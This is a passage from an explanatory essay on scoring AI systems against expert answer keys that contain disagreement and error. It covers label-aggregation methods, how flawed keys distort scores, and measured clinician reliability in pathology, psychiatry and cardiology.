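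The model can fit the clinicians' labels perfectly even if its assumptions are false, because with three experts and two possible answers it has seven numbers to estimate (two error rates per expert and the share of harmful replies) and only seven independent counts to estimate them from. For example, A may have trained with both B and C and picked up some of each one's mistakes, which would also explain why A agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other. More experts make it easier to check the assumptions.

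The labels in the example are also consistent with all three clinicians being usually wrong and every correct answer being the reverse of the one the algorithm chose. As *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains, ruling this out requires assuming that at least one particular labeller is informative. Starting from the majority vote relies on a similar but unstated assumption.

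Finally, Singer and colleagues found that the algorithm's probabilities were overconfident on average across the 39 data sets, whereas vote shares tend to be underconfident. One reason is that the standard version treats the estimated error rates as exact. Pullin and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version that allows for uncertainty about them. Another option is to average the algorithm's probabilities with the vote shares and then adjust the result using cases with known answers. Singer and colleagues found that this gave an average calibration error of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for majority voting.

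### Consensus theory

Anthropologists developed a closely related method because they often ask questions without knowing the right answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed that people who know a subject well agree with one another more than people who don't. Tennis players, for example, should give more similar answers to questions about tennis than non-players do.

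In their model, person $i$ knows the answer to a question with probability $D_i$, called competence, and otherwise guesses. If a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability $D_i + (1-D_i)/2$. Two people give the same answer whenever both know it, and half the time otherwise, so the share of questions on which they match is

$$m_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad D_i D_j = 2m_{ij} - 1.$$

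In the clinicians' example, A matches B on 68% of the replies and C on 68%, while B and C match on 58%. The three products of competences are therefore .36, .36 and .16, and

$$D_A = \sqrt{\frac{.36 \times .36}{.16}} = .9.$$

B and C each have a competence of .4. With lucky guesses included, A is right 95% of the time and B and C are each right 70% of the time, the same figures the Dawid-Skene algorithm reached after many rounds. An evaluator can then weight the clinicians' answers by competence to find the most probable label.

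The theory makes the same two assumptions as Dawid and Skene's and adds a third, that all questions are equally difficult for a given person. Romney and colleagues report that it works well even when this isn't strictly true. But it could go wrong on misleading scans like those in the majority-vote example, because experts who agree on the wrong answer look highly competent.

This is less of a problem in anthropology. Romney and colleagues discuss a study in which James Boster walked Aguaruna informants through gardens in Peru and asked them to name varieties of manioc. The people who agreed most with the others were also the most consistent when he asked again. If knowledgeable speakers all use the same name for a plant, that is its name. But a bone can be broken even if every radiologist thinks it is intact, so applying the theory to diagnosis requires separate evidence.

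Weller and Mann (1997), in *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory*, applied a consensus model to readings of elbow X-rays without giving it the correct diagnoses. They compared its estimates of the diagnoses and the raters' competence with follow-up data on the patients. They also ran 1,200 simulated data sets to test the effect of raters leaning towards one answer, which the model does not allow for. When the raters were highly competent, the model's estimates were accurate despite such biases. This supports using the model for panels of skilled radiologists, although a simple majority vote would also do well for those panels.

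Under consensus theory, the answers of people who share the same knowledge should all correlate positively, apart from chance. When some clearly correlate negatively, Romney and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't apply. Two groups of clinicians with opposite ideas about what makes a good reply could produce this pattern. Later versions of the theory can estimate a separate answer key for each group, and *The Interval Consensus Model* extends the theory to answers given as ranges.

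### Weighting experts by reputation or results

Six workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran suggest that giving more weight to the most respected experts, as an alternative to inferring competence from agreement, won't help much. Before answering, participants rated how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do. The ratings people received from others closely matched their ratings of themselves, with correlations between .68 and .94, even in workshops where most participants had only heard a one-minute introduction from each person.

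But these ratings predicted accuracy poorly. For the final answers, the correlations between peer-rated status and error ranged from −.47 to .12, where a negative number means that respected experts were closer to the truth. None of the six was statistically significant, but five were negative and the average was about −.2, so respected experts may have been slightly more accurate. An evaluator would still learn very little from reputation. In nearly every workshop, the average of the group's final estimates was about as good as the most respected member's first estimate, or better.

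Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by measured performance. Each expert estimates the unknown quantities and also answers calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values will fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from these shares at least as much by chance.

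| 20 calibration questions | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | .62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | .0001 |

An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. In this invented example, B's ranges miss half of the true values. A's statistical accuracy is more than 4,000 times B's, so B would have almost no influence even with much narrower ranges.

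Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 530 experts in 49 panels. They set the weights on about 80% of each panel's calibration questions and tested the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels, though the study measured success by the same product of accuracy and informativeness that sets the weights. The performance-weighted forecasts had much narrower ranges than the equally weighted ones and slightly lower statistical accuracy.

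Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts could be luck by randomly exchanging answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times. If the experts were equally good, this should make no difference on average. The real panels differed from the scrambled ones far more than would be expected by chance. The researchers estimate that experts may have been interchangeable in about a fifth of the panels.

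The weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, seven experts' weights swung between 0 and 1 depending on which 13 questions the researchers used to set them. Rowe and Wright, who favour equal weights, argue that organisers rarely have enough records of past performance to set better ones. Cooke's calibration questions create only a short record of performance.

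Much of the improvement in single-number forecasts didn't require performance weights. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, and the true number was 200. When the researchers instead combined the experts' full probability distributions and took the median of the result, they got close to 200 even with equal weights. Across all panels, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times as large as from this method, and 1.65 times as large as from the performance-weighted version. (The second comparison is generous, because the questions that set the weights were also the ones the researchers scored.)

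Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels of at least ten experts each, 698 experts in all, to see whether agreement or panel size predicts accuracy, and found that agreement does not. Experts counted as agreeing when their ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges. In panels that were accurate on the whole, experts who agreed more with their colleagues were also more accurate, but in inaccurate panels they were less accurate. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a panel is accurate therefore can't tell whether to reward agreement or penalise it.

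The experts' errors were also far from independent, with an average correlation of .39 between the positions of the true values within different experts' distributions. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and consensus theory rely on independence, which is probably rare among real experts. Larger panels did not have smaller average errors either, but this result may not apply to most AI labels. Some of the forecasts were wrong by many orders of magnitude, and a few such errors can ruin an average, whereas a clinician who grades from 1 to 5 can be off by at most 4.

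Developers can use this idea by mixing cases with known answers into an ordinary labelling job. For mammograms, they could include scans with biopsy results and give more weight to the radiologists who read those scans correctly. This won't work for rating replies to a suicidal user, because those replies have no known outcomes.

### Keeping the disagreement

All these methods end with one answer per case and discard the rest. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who had collected labels for medical text, argued that the single correct label is a myth. They thought disagreement often meant that a sentence was ambiguous or that the categories didn't fit it, and that stricter instructions might only hide this. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that developers should expect experts' labels to differ, because several answers can be plausible. She called this human label variation and argued that removing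 it distorts both training and evaluation. Federico Cabitza and colleagues defended a similar position, perspectivism, in 2023. Developers who follow its weak form collect many labels and then combine them, while those who follow its strong form keep the different labels throughout training and testing.

One way to score a system without choosing a single correct answer is to compare its output with the distribution of expert labels. If six of ten clinicians call a reply acceptable, a system that gives "acceptable" a probability of 60% gets a perfect score, and one that gives it 90% gets a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. This method needs large panels. If 60% of all clinicians would accept the reply, the share in a random panel of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so even a system that gives exactly 60% will often appear to be wrong.

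Another option is to accept any answer that enough experts gave, for example at least two out of five. This is sensible for a treatment question with several good options. But on a yes-or-no question with a 3–2 split, both answers count as correct, so the question can't distinguish between systems. Suppose this happens on 30% of the questions, and two systems get 60% and 80% of the others right. Their scores rise to 72% and 86%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

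Evaluators can also report separate results for each school of thought. Suppose some clinicians want a chatbot to state its limits in every reply, while others think this drives distressed users away. The following scores are invented.

| | First school | Second school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| System Y | 65 | 85 | 75 |

On average, the two systems look equally good, but no clinician in either school would agree. A hospital that follows the first school can use the table to choose X. Asking clinicians about their approach before they grade is safer than looking for groups in the grades afterwards, because a small panel will often seem to split into camps by chance.

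A common objection is that these methods can treat mistakes as legitimate disagreement. Each of the 789 teeth on which only the fifth dentist reported decay either has decay or doesn't. If a system correctly and confidently calls one of them healthy, scoring it against the distribution of labels penalises it for not giving decay a 20% chance. The votes are evidence about the tooth, and the system's prediction doesn't need to match them. Plank accepts that annotators also make mistakes, but you can't tell from a set of labels which ones are mistakes.

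The other objection is that separate scores may not show developers and buyers which system is better. X and Y have no ranking until someone decides how much each school counts. If the first school gets 60% of the weight, X wins by 78 to 73, and if it gets 40%, Y wins by 77 to 72. But a single score depends on the same decision. A majority vote gives all the weight to whichever school has more members on the panel, which may depend only on whom the developers happened to recruit.

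Whether to combine expert judgements or keep them apart depends on why the experts disagree. Averaging or voting is reasonable when the differences come from careless mistakes. If there is a fact that nobody has established yet, such as whether a tooth is decayed, a calibrated probability is better than a vote or a list of opinions. The case for separate scores is strongest when the experts have different values. Evaluators can look for such cases by showing each expert the others' reasons and asking for a second private answer, as in the Delphi method. Disagreement that remains is less likely to come from careless mistakes. Publishing each expert's labels lets other researchers combine them differently.

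## What a score against disputed answers shows

Even a good method of combining expert judgements leaves some errors in the answer key. An AI system's score against that key reflects the experts' mistakes as well as its own, and how the experts' mistakes affect the score depends mostly on whether the system makes the same ones.

### When the mistakes are independent

Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions. The system is right with probability $a$, the key is right with probability $q$, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. The system gets a point when both are right, which has probability $aq$. It also gets a point when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its expected score is therefore

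$$s = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

The table shows the scores when the key is right on 85% of the questions.

| System's true accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| 95% | 80.75% | 0.75% | 81.5% |
| 85% | 72.25% | 2.25% | 74.5% |

The systems are in the right order, but the 10 points between the last two have become 7. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$s = (1-q) + (2q-1)a.$$

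Every true difference in accuracy shrinks by the factor $2q-1$, which is .7 here. If both systems answer the same questions, an evaluator needs about twice as many of them to detect the difference as with a perfect key. When $q$ is .5, every system scores 50%, and when $q$ is lower, better systems get lower scores. Differences shrink less on multiple-choice questions, because a system that is wrong usually won't pick the same wrong option as the key.

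*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against pooled human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. This holds for yes-or-no questions with independent mistakes, because any system that is right more than half the time then scores below its true accuracy. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* tested models on Japanese case reports. The researchers re-examined 200 random test cases, found at least one label to correct in 8 of them, and similarly concluded that their scores might slightly understate the models' performance.

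An evaluator who knows $q$ can also work backwards from the score to the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{s + q - 1}{2q - 1}.$$

With a score of 81.5% and a $q$ of .85, the formula gives an accuracy of 95%. But the result is sensitive to $q$, which evaluators rarely know well. If $q$ is .90, the same score implies an accuracy of 89%. If it is .80, the formula gives 102.5%, which is impossible. A score clearly above $q$ therefore means that the evaluator has underestimated the key's accuracy or that the system shares some of the key's mistakes.

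### When the system shares the experts' mistakes

Let $b$ be the share of questions on which the system and the key are both wrong. Whether or not the mistakes are independent, the score on yes-or-no questions is

$$s = a + q - 1 + 2b.$$

For a given accuracy, a system scores higher with each mistake it shares with the key. The next table uses 100 questions and a key with 15 wrong answers.

| System | True accuracy | Mistakes shared with the key | Score |
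|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 0 | 85% |
| X, independent mistakes | 95% | 0.75 on average | 81.5% |
| Y, some shared mistakes | 85% | 10 | 90% |
| Z, exactly the key's mistakes | 85% | 15 | 100% |

Y is wrong three times as often as X but outscores both X and the perfect system. A system with Y's accuracy would outscore X if at least six of its mistakes matched mistakes in the key.

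Shared mistakes are plausible whenever a system learns from labels made by the same kind of experts who wrote the key. Some cases may also mislead both people and machines. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined magnified images of skin that AI models consistently misclassified. Dermatologists also agreed with the correct labels much less on these images (a kappa of .08) than on a control set (.61). Their agreement with one another, measured with a different version of kappa, fell less, from .46 on the control set to .28. This is roughly what one would expect if the dermatologists were making some of the same mistakes.

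Shared mistakes can also make a system look fair when it isn't. *TRIAGE* points out that a model may appear accurate for a group of patients because it reproduces a historical bias in their diagnoses. If doctors have long missed a disease in women, a model that also misses it is scored as correct for those patients, while a model that finds it loses points for false alarms.

The score only measures how often the system matches the key, so Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, recommend that studies without a reference standard report "agreement" with the comparison method instead of "accuracy", "sensitivity" and "specificity". They define a reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition. It can be a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that,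 a substitute that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. Under this rule, Z's 100% would be reported as agreement with a panel, but readers still couldn't tell from it that Z is less accurate than X.

### Why experts score badly on disputed cases

Human experts also get low scores against a disputed key, which can make a weak AI system look as good as they are. Elangovan and colleagues model the experts' scores with a biased coin. If a share $p$ of experts would choose the majority label on a case, another expert with similar training should match that label with probability $p$, so that expert's expected accuracy against the key is also $p$. The model does not consider whether the majority label is correct.

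| Share of experts choosing the majority label | Expected score of another expert | Expected score of a coin flip | Expert's chance of at least 80 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | almost zero |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | about 1 in 60,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 99% |

When experts are evenly split between two answers, the test can't distinguish an expert's answers from coin flips. At 60% agreement, an expert's expected score is only 10 points higher than a coin flip's, and that difference can easily be missed with a small test set. On ten questions, coin flips have a 5% chance of matching the key at least eight times.

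Rare conditions reduce F1 scores further. If a share $m$ of the cases are positive according to the majority, and the expert matches the majority equally often on positive and negative cases, the expected F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}.$$

An expert who matches the majority 90% of the time has an expected F1 of .90 if half the cases are positive, but only .15 if 1% are. The expert is equally good in both tests, so F1 scores are hard to compare between sets of cases with different shares of positives.

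### The chest X-ray test

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on the 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, for which the answer key was the majority vote of five radiologists. They compared three AI systems with three other radiologists who had not voted on the key. Where the panel split 3–2, the model predicts that these three radiologists will match the majority 60% of the time, and they averaged 63%. They averaged 95% where the panel was unanimous, slightly below the predicted 100%.

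The most striking result is for enlarged hearts. Over all 500 X-rays, Google's Gemini 3 had an F1 of .66, close to the radiologists' average of .68. On the 162 X-rays where the panel was unanimous, Gemini 3 scored .35 and the radiologists .70. Elangovan and colleagues take this wider gap as evidence that the apparent equality over the full set was an illusion.

However, the unanimous X-rays included only about six enlarged hearts. Gemini 3 found four of them and raised about 13 false alarms. About half of the hearts were enlarged where the panel split 3–2, compared with 4% where it was unanimous, and this difference alone lowers F1 a great deal. By the formula above, someone who matches the majority 90% of the time would have an expected F1 of .90 in a balanced set and .40 in the unanimous one. The accuracy gap between Gemini 3 and the radiologists hardly changed, from 6 points overall to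 7 points on the unanimous cases. Gemini 3 did relatively worse on those cases, with an error rate of 9% against the radiologists' 2%, but the increase in the F1 gap greatly exaggerates the change.

Accuracy is easier to compare across levels of agreement. The table shows how many percentage points the radiologists were ahead of Gemini 3 on six of the findings.

| Finding | Panel split 3–2 | Panel split 4–1 | Panel unanimous |
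|---|---|---|---|
| Widened centre of the chest | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 5 | 13 | 26 |
| Enlarged heart | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Lung opacity | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Fluid in the lungs | −15 | −4 | −1 |

Support devices are much better evidence for the argument than enlarged hearts. Nearly half of the 345 unanimous cases are positive, and the radiologists' lead is larger on these cases than on disputed ones in both accuracy and F1. On disputed cases, Gemini 3 had a slightly higher F1 than the radiologists (.75 to .72). An evaluator who tested only on the disputed X-rays would have missed a large weakness.

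The other rows don't all follow this pattern. The radiologists' lead on collapsed lung tissue was smaller where the panel agreed, and Gemini 3 was ahead on fluid in the lungs at every level of agreement. Disputed cases can hide a difference between a system and experts, but removing them doesn't always reveal one.

### The mammography test

The second test used German screening data that Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) collected for *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Elangovan and colleagues used data from the 201,079 women whose mammograms radiologists had read without AI support. When the two readers agreed, the AI system matched their finding 58% of the time, compared with 100% for the human comparison. When the readers disagreed and a further opinion settled the case, the figures were 42% and 67%, so the gap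 fell from 42 percentage points to 25.

We can learn very little about human and AI ability from this test. The data contained no additional radiologist to compare with the AI system, so Elangovan and colleagues randomly picked one of the labels used to make the key and treated it as the human answer. The human scores would therefore have been the same regardless of the radiologists' skill. The chosen label had to match the key whenever both readers agreed, and about two thirds of the time when two of three opinions agreed.

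The AI system's score is misleading for another reason. Eisemann and colleagues explain that the software tags mammograms as "normal" when they look highly unsuspicious, so that radiologists can read them faster. It tagged 53% of this group and, judging by the scores, Elangovan and colleagues counted the other 47% as "suspicious", although the software had raised an alert on fewer than 2% of the mammograms.

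The same tags look much better when compared with outcome data. Screening found 1,202 cancers in this group, and the software had tagged only 25 of them as normal. It therefore left 98% of the known cancers for closer reading, even though its overall "accuracy" against the radiologists' opinions was 56%. The 98% may be too high because it excludes cancers that the radiologists missed, but it measures how well the tag serves its intended use.

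### Splitting the results by agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%. They also ask for the number of experts per case, the number of cases at each level and the share of positives. Readers need the share of positives to interpret the figures for enlarged hearts, for example.

The 80% threshold has little support. Elangovan and colleagues justify it by saying that a coin flip has a 2% chance of scoring at least 80% on 30 yes-or-no questions. The real probability is about 0.07%, and 2% is the chance of scoring at least 70%. If most of the test cases are clear, a system can also score above 80% overall and still be much worse than experts on the clear cases. It makes more sense to report results for clear and disputed cases separately whenever there are enough labels.

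A bigger difficulty is that unanimous cases may be the easy ones. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad AI answers and split on borderline ones. This finding is partly circular, because the same physicians' verdicts were used to measure each answer's quality. When Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality without the verdict in question, the pattern was weaker but still there.

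Suppose 70 of 100 cases are easy and the panel gets all of them right. On the other 30, the panel is divided and its majority label is right 60% of the time. Two systems make mistakes independently of the panel.

| | True accuracy, easy cases | True accuracy, hard cases | True accuracy overall | Score, easy cases | Score, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 98% | 60% | 86.6% | 98% | 52% |
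| System Y | 96% | 85% | 92.7% | 96% | 57% |

An evaluator who trusts only the unanimous cases would choose X, although Y is right far more often on the cases where experts need help. The scores on those hard cases do favour Y, but the poor answer key shrinks a difference of 25 points to 5, which is too small to detect with 30 cases. Removing the hard cases makes the score more reliable but limits it to easier cases, so evaluators who care about the hard ones need a better source of truth for them, such as a biopsy.

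Five votes are also only a rough measure of agreement. If experts are evenly split on a case, a random panel of five will still vote 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time. If 90% of experts would give the same answer, the panel will be unanimous only 59% of the time. In a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of case, about one in ten unanimous votes would be on a case that divides experts evenly. This may partly explain why the additional radiologists didn't reach 100% on the unanimous X-rays.

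Splitting the cases by how much the experts agreed doesn't reveal mistakes they all made either. If all five radiologists misread a scan, it goes into the group whose answers are supposed to be the most certain.

### Scoring against many possible keys

Evaluators can also keep the disputed cases and allow for doubt about the reference answers. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this for photographs of skin conditions in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. Dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses for each case, choosing from 419 conditions. In earlier work, researchers gave a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and so on, and used the condition with the highest total as the reference answer.

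Stutz and colleagues instead generated 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all compatible to some degree with the dermatologists' lists. Each set has its own most likely condition, so each provides a slightly different answer key. A system's adjusted accuracy is its average score over all the answer keys.

One photograph shows the advantage of this method. Six dermatologists' leading diagnoses were hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The older method puts hemangioma first. Two AI models each included hemangioma among three possible conditions, so both would get full marks, but only the second also included melanoma. Over the generated keys, the first model scored 70% and the second 100%. When a different statistical model generated the keys, the scores were 52% and 99%.

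In at least a quarter of cases, there was significant doubt about which condition should come first. The share of cases in which a classifier's three guesses included the reference answer varied by up to 4 percentage points, depending on which generated answer key the researchers used. When they required the guesses of four classifiers to include the two or three most likely conditions, instead of only the first, all the scores fell sharply and the ranking changed. A developer could therefore choose a different classifier depending on how the evaluation treats the experts' second and third choices.

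Stutz and colleagues conclude that the standard method usually overestimates performance. This is true if performance means how well a system would match an answer key that might have come out differently. But the system's true accuracy is not necessarily lower than its standard score, because even a system that always gave the right diagnosis would lose points whenever a generated key ranked a different condition first.

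The adjusted scores also depend on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues could not determine the right level of trust from the data, so they reported results for a range of levels. More dermatologists would reduce the doubt caused by few or careless labels, but not the doubt caused by a photograph that shows too little. Like the Dawid-Skene algorithm, the method assumes that the experts' judgements are independent.

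### Two meanings of a human ceiling

Researchers often describe agreement between experts as a ceiling on an AI system's score. "Ceiling" can mean the score a typical expert gets or the highest score any system could get, and these can differ widely. Suppose three experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, make mistakes independently, and set the answer key by majority vote. The key is then right 89.6% of the time.

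| Comparison | Expected match |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 68% |
| A fourth, equally good expert with the key | 74% |
| A system that is always right with the key | 90% |
| A system that always predicts the majority label with the key | 100% |

A system can beat the typical expert's 74% just by being more accurate. Whether it can score far above 90% depends on why the experts make mistakes. If they slip at random, a system that sees only the case can't predict when the vote will be wrong, so it can't expect to score above 90%. If a particular kind of shadow misleads all three experts, a system can learn to make the same mistake and get closer to 100%.

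*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) confirmed with simulations that a model can match an annotator more often than two annotators match each other. This happened especially when the annotators were careless and had different ideas of how to classify the cases.

Elangovan and colleagues respond that when agreement is 60%, humans and machines should both score about 60%, and that a lead of about ten points can easily be due to chance. On 100 questions, someone with an expected score of 60% will get between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time. But this argument holds only if the system's answers vary in the same way as the experts' do. A system that reliably predicts the majority label would score close to 100%, and a larger test set wouldn't remove its lead.

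Their own X-ray data contain a possible example. The panel split 3–2 on whether 76 of the X-rays showed fluid in the lungs. Gemini 3 matched the majority on 75% of them, while the three outside radiologists averaged 60%. This is one of many comparisons, so the difference may be partly due to chance. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 64%, which makes Gemini 3's score less impressive.

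A system that scores above the typical expert may therefore be more accurate than the experts, or it may be better at predicting the panel's mistakes. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly argues that a classifier scoring higher than a realistic simulation of a human may only have learned the noise in the data set. The paper concludes that a popular data set for detecting controversial topics was exhausted, because researchers could no longer use it to tell with confidence which methods were better.

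The comparison with a typical expert's score also has to be fair. An expert whose own vote helped decide the key has an advantage over the AI system. If five panelists each choose at random between two answers, each one matches the majority 69% of the time, while an outsider who also chooses at random matches it 50% of the time.

*Deciphering the Morphology of Motor Evoked Potentials* avoids this problem. Five neurologists labelled recordings of muscle responses, and the researchers scored each neurologist against the other four. Four votes can tie, so the researchers made four answer keys, each from the majority vote of a different three of those four, and averaged the neurologist's scores across them. A three-vote key is usually less reliable than the five-vote key used for an algorithm, so the comparison can still slightly disadvantage the neurologist.

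Such comparisons require several complete sets of labels, which can leave few usable cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the images clear enough to judge in 318 cases, but the public data didn't always show which dermatologist gave which diagnosis, and the researchers could reconstruct this for only 78. The dermatologists gave more diagnoses per case, were less confident and reached a weaker consensus on these 78 than on the 240 excluded cases, so their scores are probably lower than they would be on all 318.

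## Clinical diagnosis: how reliable the labels are

The scoring formulas treat the accuracy of the answer key as known. For most diagnoses nobody knows it, but researchers have measured how often clinicians agree with one another and with their own earlier judgments. Agreement varies a great deal between diagnoses, even when the same clinicians make them.

### Breast biopsies

When a mammogram looks suspicious, a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope, and doctors usually treat the pathologist's diagnosis as final. Between 2011 and 2014, researchers had 115 pathologists in eight US states each diagnose 60 biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per case. The pathologists chose from four diagnoses: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts), and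 invasive cancer.

Three internationally recognised specialists set the reference answers by reading every slide independently and then meeting to settle the cases they disagreed on. The 115 pathologists matched these answers on 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. At least nine months later, 49 of them read their slides again.

| Diagnosis | Match with the specialists' consensus | Same pathologist, both readings | Different pathologists |
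|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |

The pathologists disagreed with their own earlier readings of atypia almost as often as with their colleagues' readings, unlike Shanteau's livestock judges, who were at least consistent. This is probably because tissue changes gradually from benign to malignant, while the diagnostic categories have sharp boundaries. More readings of a slide near a boundary will show how often pathologists call it atypia, but may never settle the diagnosis.

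The specialists had trouble with atypia too. Their first readings matched the consensus on 80% of those cases, even though their own votes helped decide it. In 17 of the 240 cases, the specialists initially disagreed and their final answer differed from the participants' most common one. Substituting the participants' answer in these cases hardly changed the results, so the low agreement wasn't due to who was on the panel. But the researchers had no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did.

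Pathologists matched the consensus more often when they felt fairly sure of a reading (79%) than when they did not (60%). An evaluator who kept only the confident readings would get a better answer key, but about one label in five would still differ from the consensus.

The 75.3% figure understates agreement in ordinary practice, because 30% of the test cases were atypia, compared with only 4% to 10% of real biopsies. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* gives an adjusted estimate that the specialists' consensus would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses overall, but only about 38% of atypia diagnoses. In 54% of atypia diagnoses, the consensus would be milder than the original diagnosis. Developers who take their labels from hospital records could therefore have a data set in which most atypia labels are wrong, even though more than 90% of all labels are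 right.

AI systems read digital scans of the slides, and pathologists still seem to disagree when they read these scans. *Lost in digitization*, a systematic review of digital pathology, includes a breast cancer study in which agreement was 94% for invasive cancer and 37% for atypia. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, a 2019 AI study, used the consensus of three pathologists on 240 biopsies as its reference, and 30% of the regions that the experts marked were atypia. A single overall score on such a test covers both labels that almost any pathologist would confirm and labels that many would dispute.

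### Psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatrists have no tissue to examine. Before publishing the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested the new criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports reasonably precise estimates of kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, for 23 diagnoses. Fourteen were .40 or higher, six were between .20 and .39, and three were below .20.

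| Diagnosis (adults) | Kappa, all sites | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia | .78 | .75, .80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | .67 | .63, .69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | .56 | .27, .73 |
| Schizophrenia | .46 | .39, .50 |
| Major depression | .28 | .13, .42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | .20 | one site |

A kappa of .28 is easier to picture as a second opinion. If clinicians diagnose major depression in 30% of patients, as they roughly did at these sites, and one clinician has made the diagnosis, the chance that another will agree is

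$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.28 = 0.50.$$

The same calculation for PTSD gives about 80%. In a test set with one psychiatrist's diagnosis per patient, the PTSD labels would therefore be fairly reliable, but a second clinician would reject about half of the depression labels.

The criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the result. The field trials' explanation is that most patients had several overlapping problems. One clinician might diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD in the same patient, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would then agree only on PTSD. An evaluator could reduce this kind of disagreement by telling clinicians whether to list every disorder whose criteria the patient meets. An earlier edition of the manual did something similar by letting some diagnoses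 override others, but clinicians lost useful information about their patients.

Some of the disagreement may also have come from the patients. The interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, and people don't tell every interviewer the same things. Two psychiatrists reading the same transcript would probably agree more often. A test that gives an AI system a transcript may therefore have more reliable labels than the field trials suggest, but those labels depend on what one interviewer asked.

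Reliability differs between sites, so a figure from one site may not hold at another. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was .73 at the Mayo Clinic and .27 in San Antonio, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Developers who recruit their own clinicians have to measure how well those clinicians agree.

### What parity with clinicians means

Disagreement among clinicians makes it easy for a model to match them on average. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, tested eleven models on 30 invented patients. The models had to assign each patient to one of three cardiovascular risk categories under European guidelines. For 20 patients, this meant calculating ten-year risk with a published formula, SCORE2, and applying a threshold for the patient's age. The other ten had conditions,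 such as diabetes, for which the guidelines assign a category without the formula.

Three senior cardiologists set the reference answers independently, then discussed the three patients they had disagreed on. Eight other doctors classified the same patients. Their weighted kappas with the reference ranged from .15 to .93, and their pooled kappa was .52. Ferreira Santos and colleagues write that five of the eleven models matched or beat .52, but in their own results eight did. GPT-4o scored highest, at .69.

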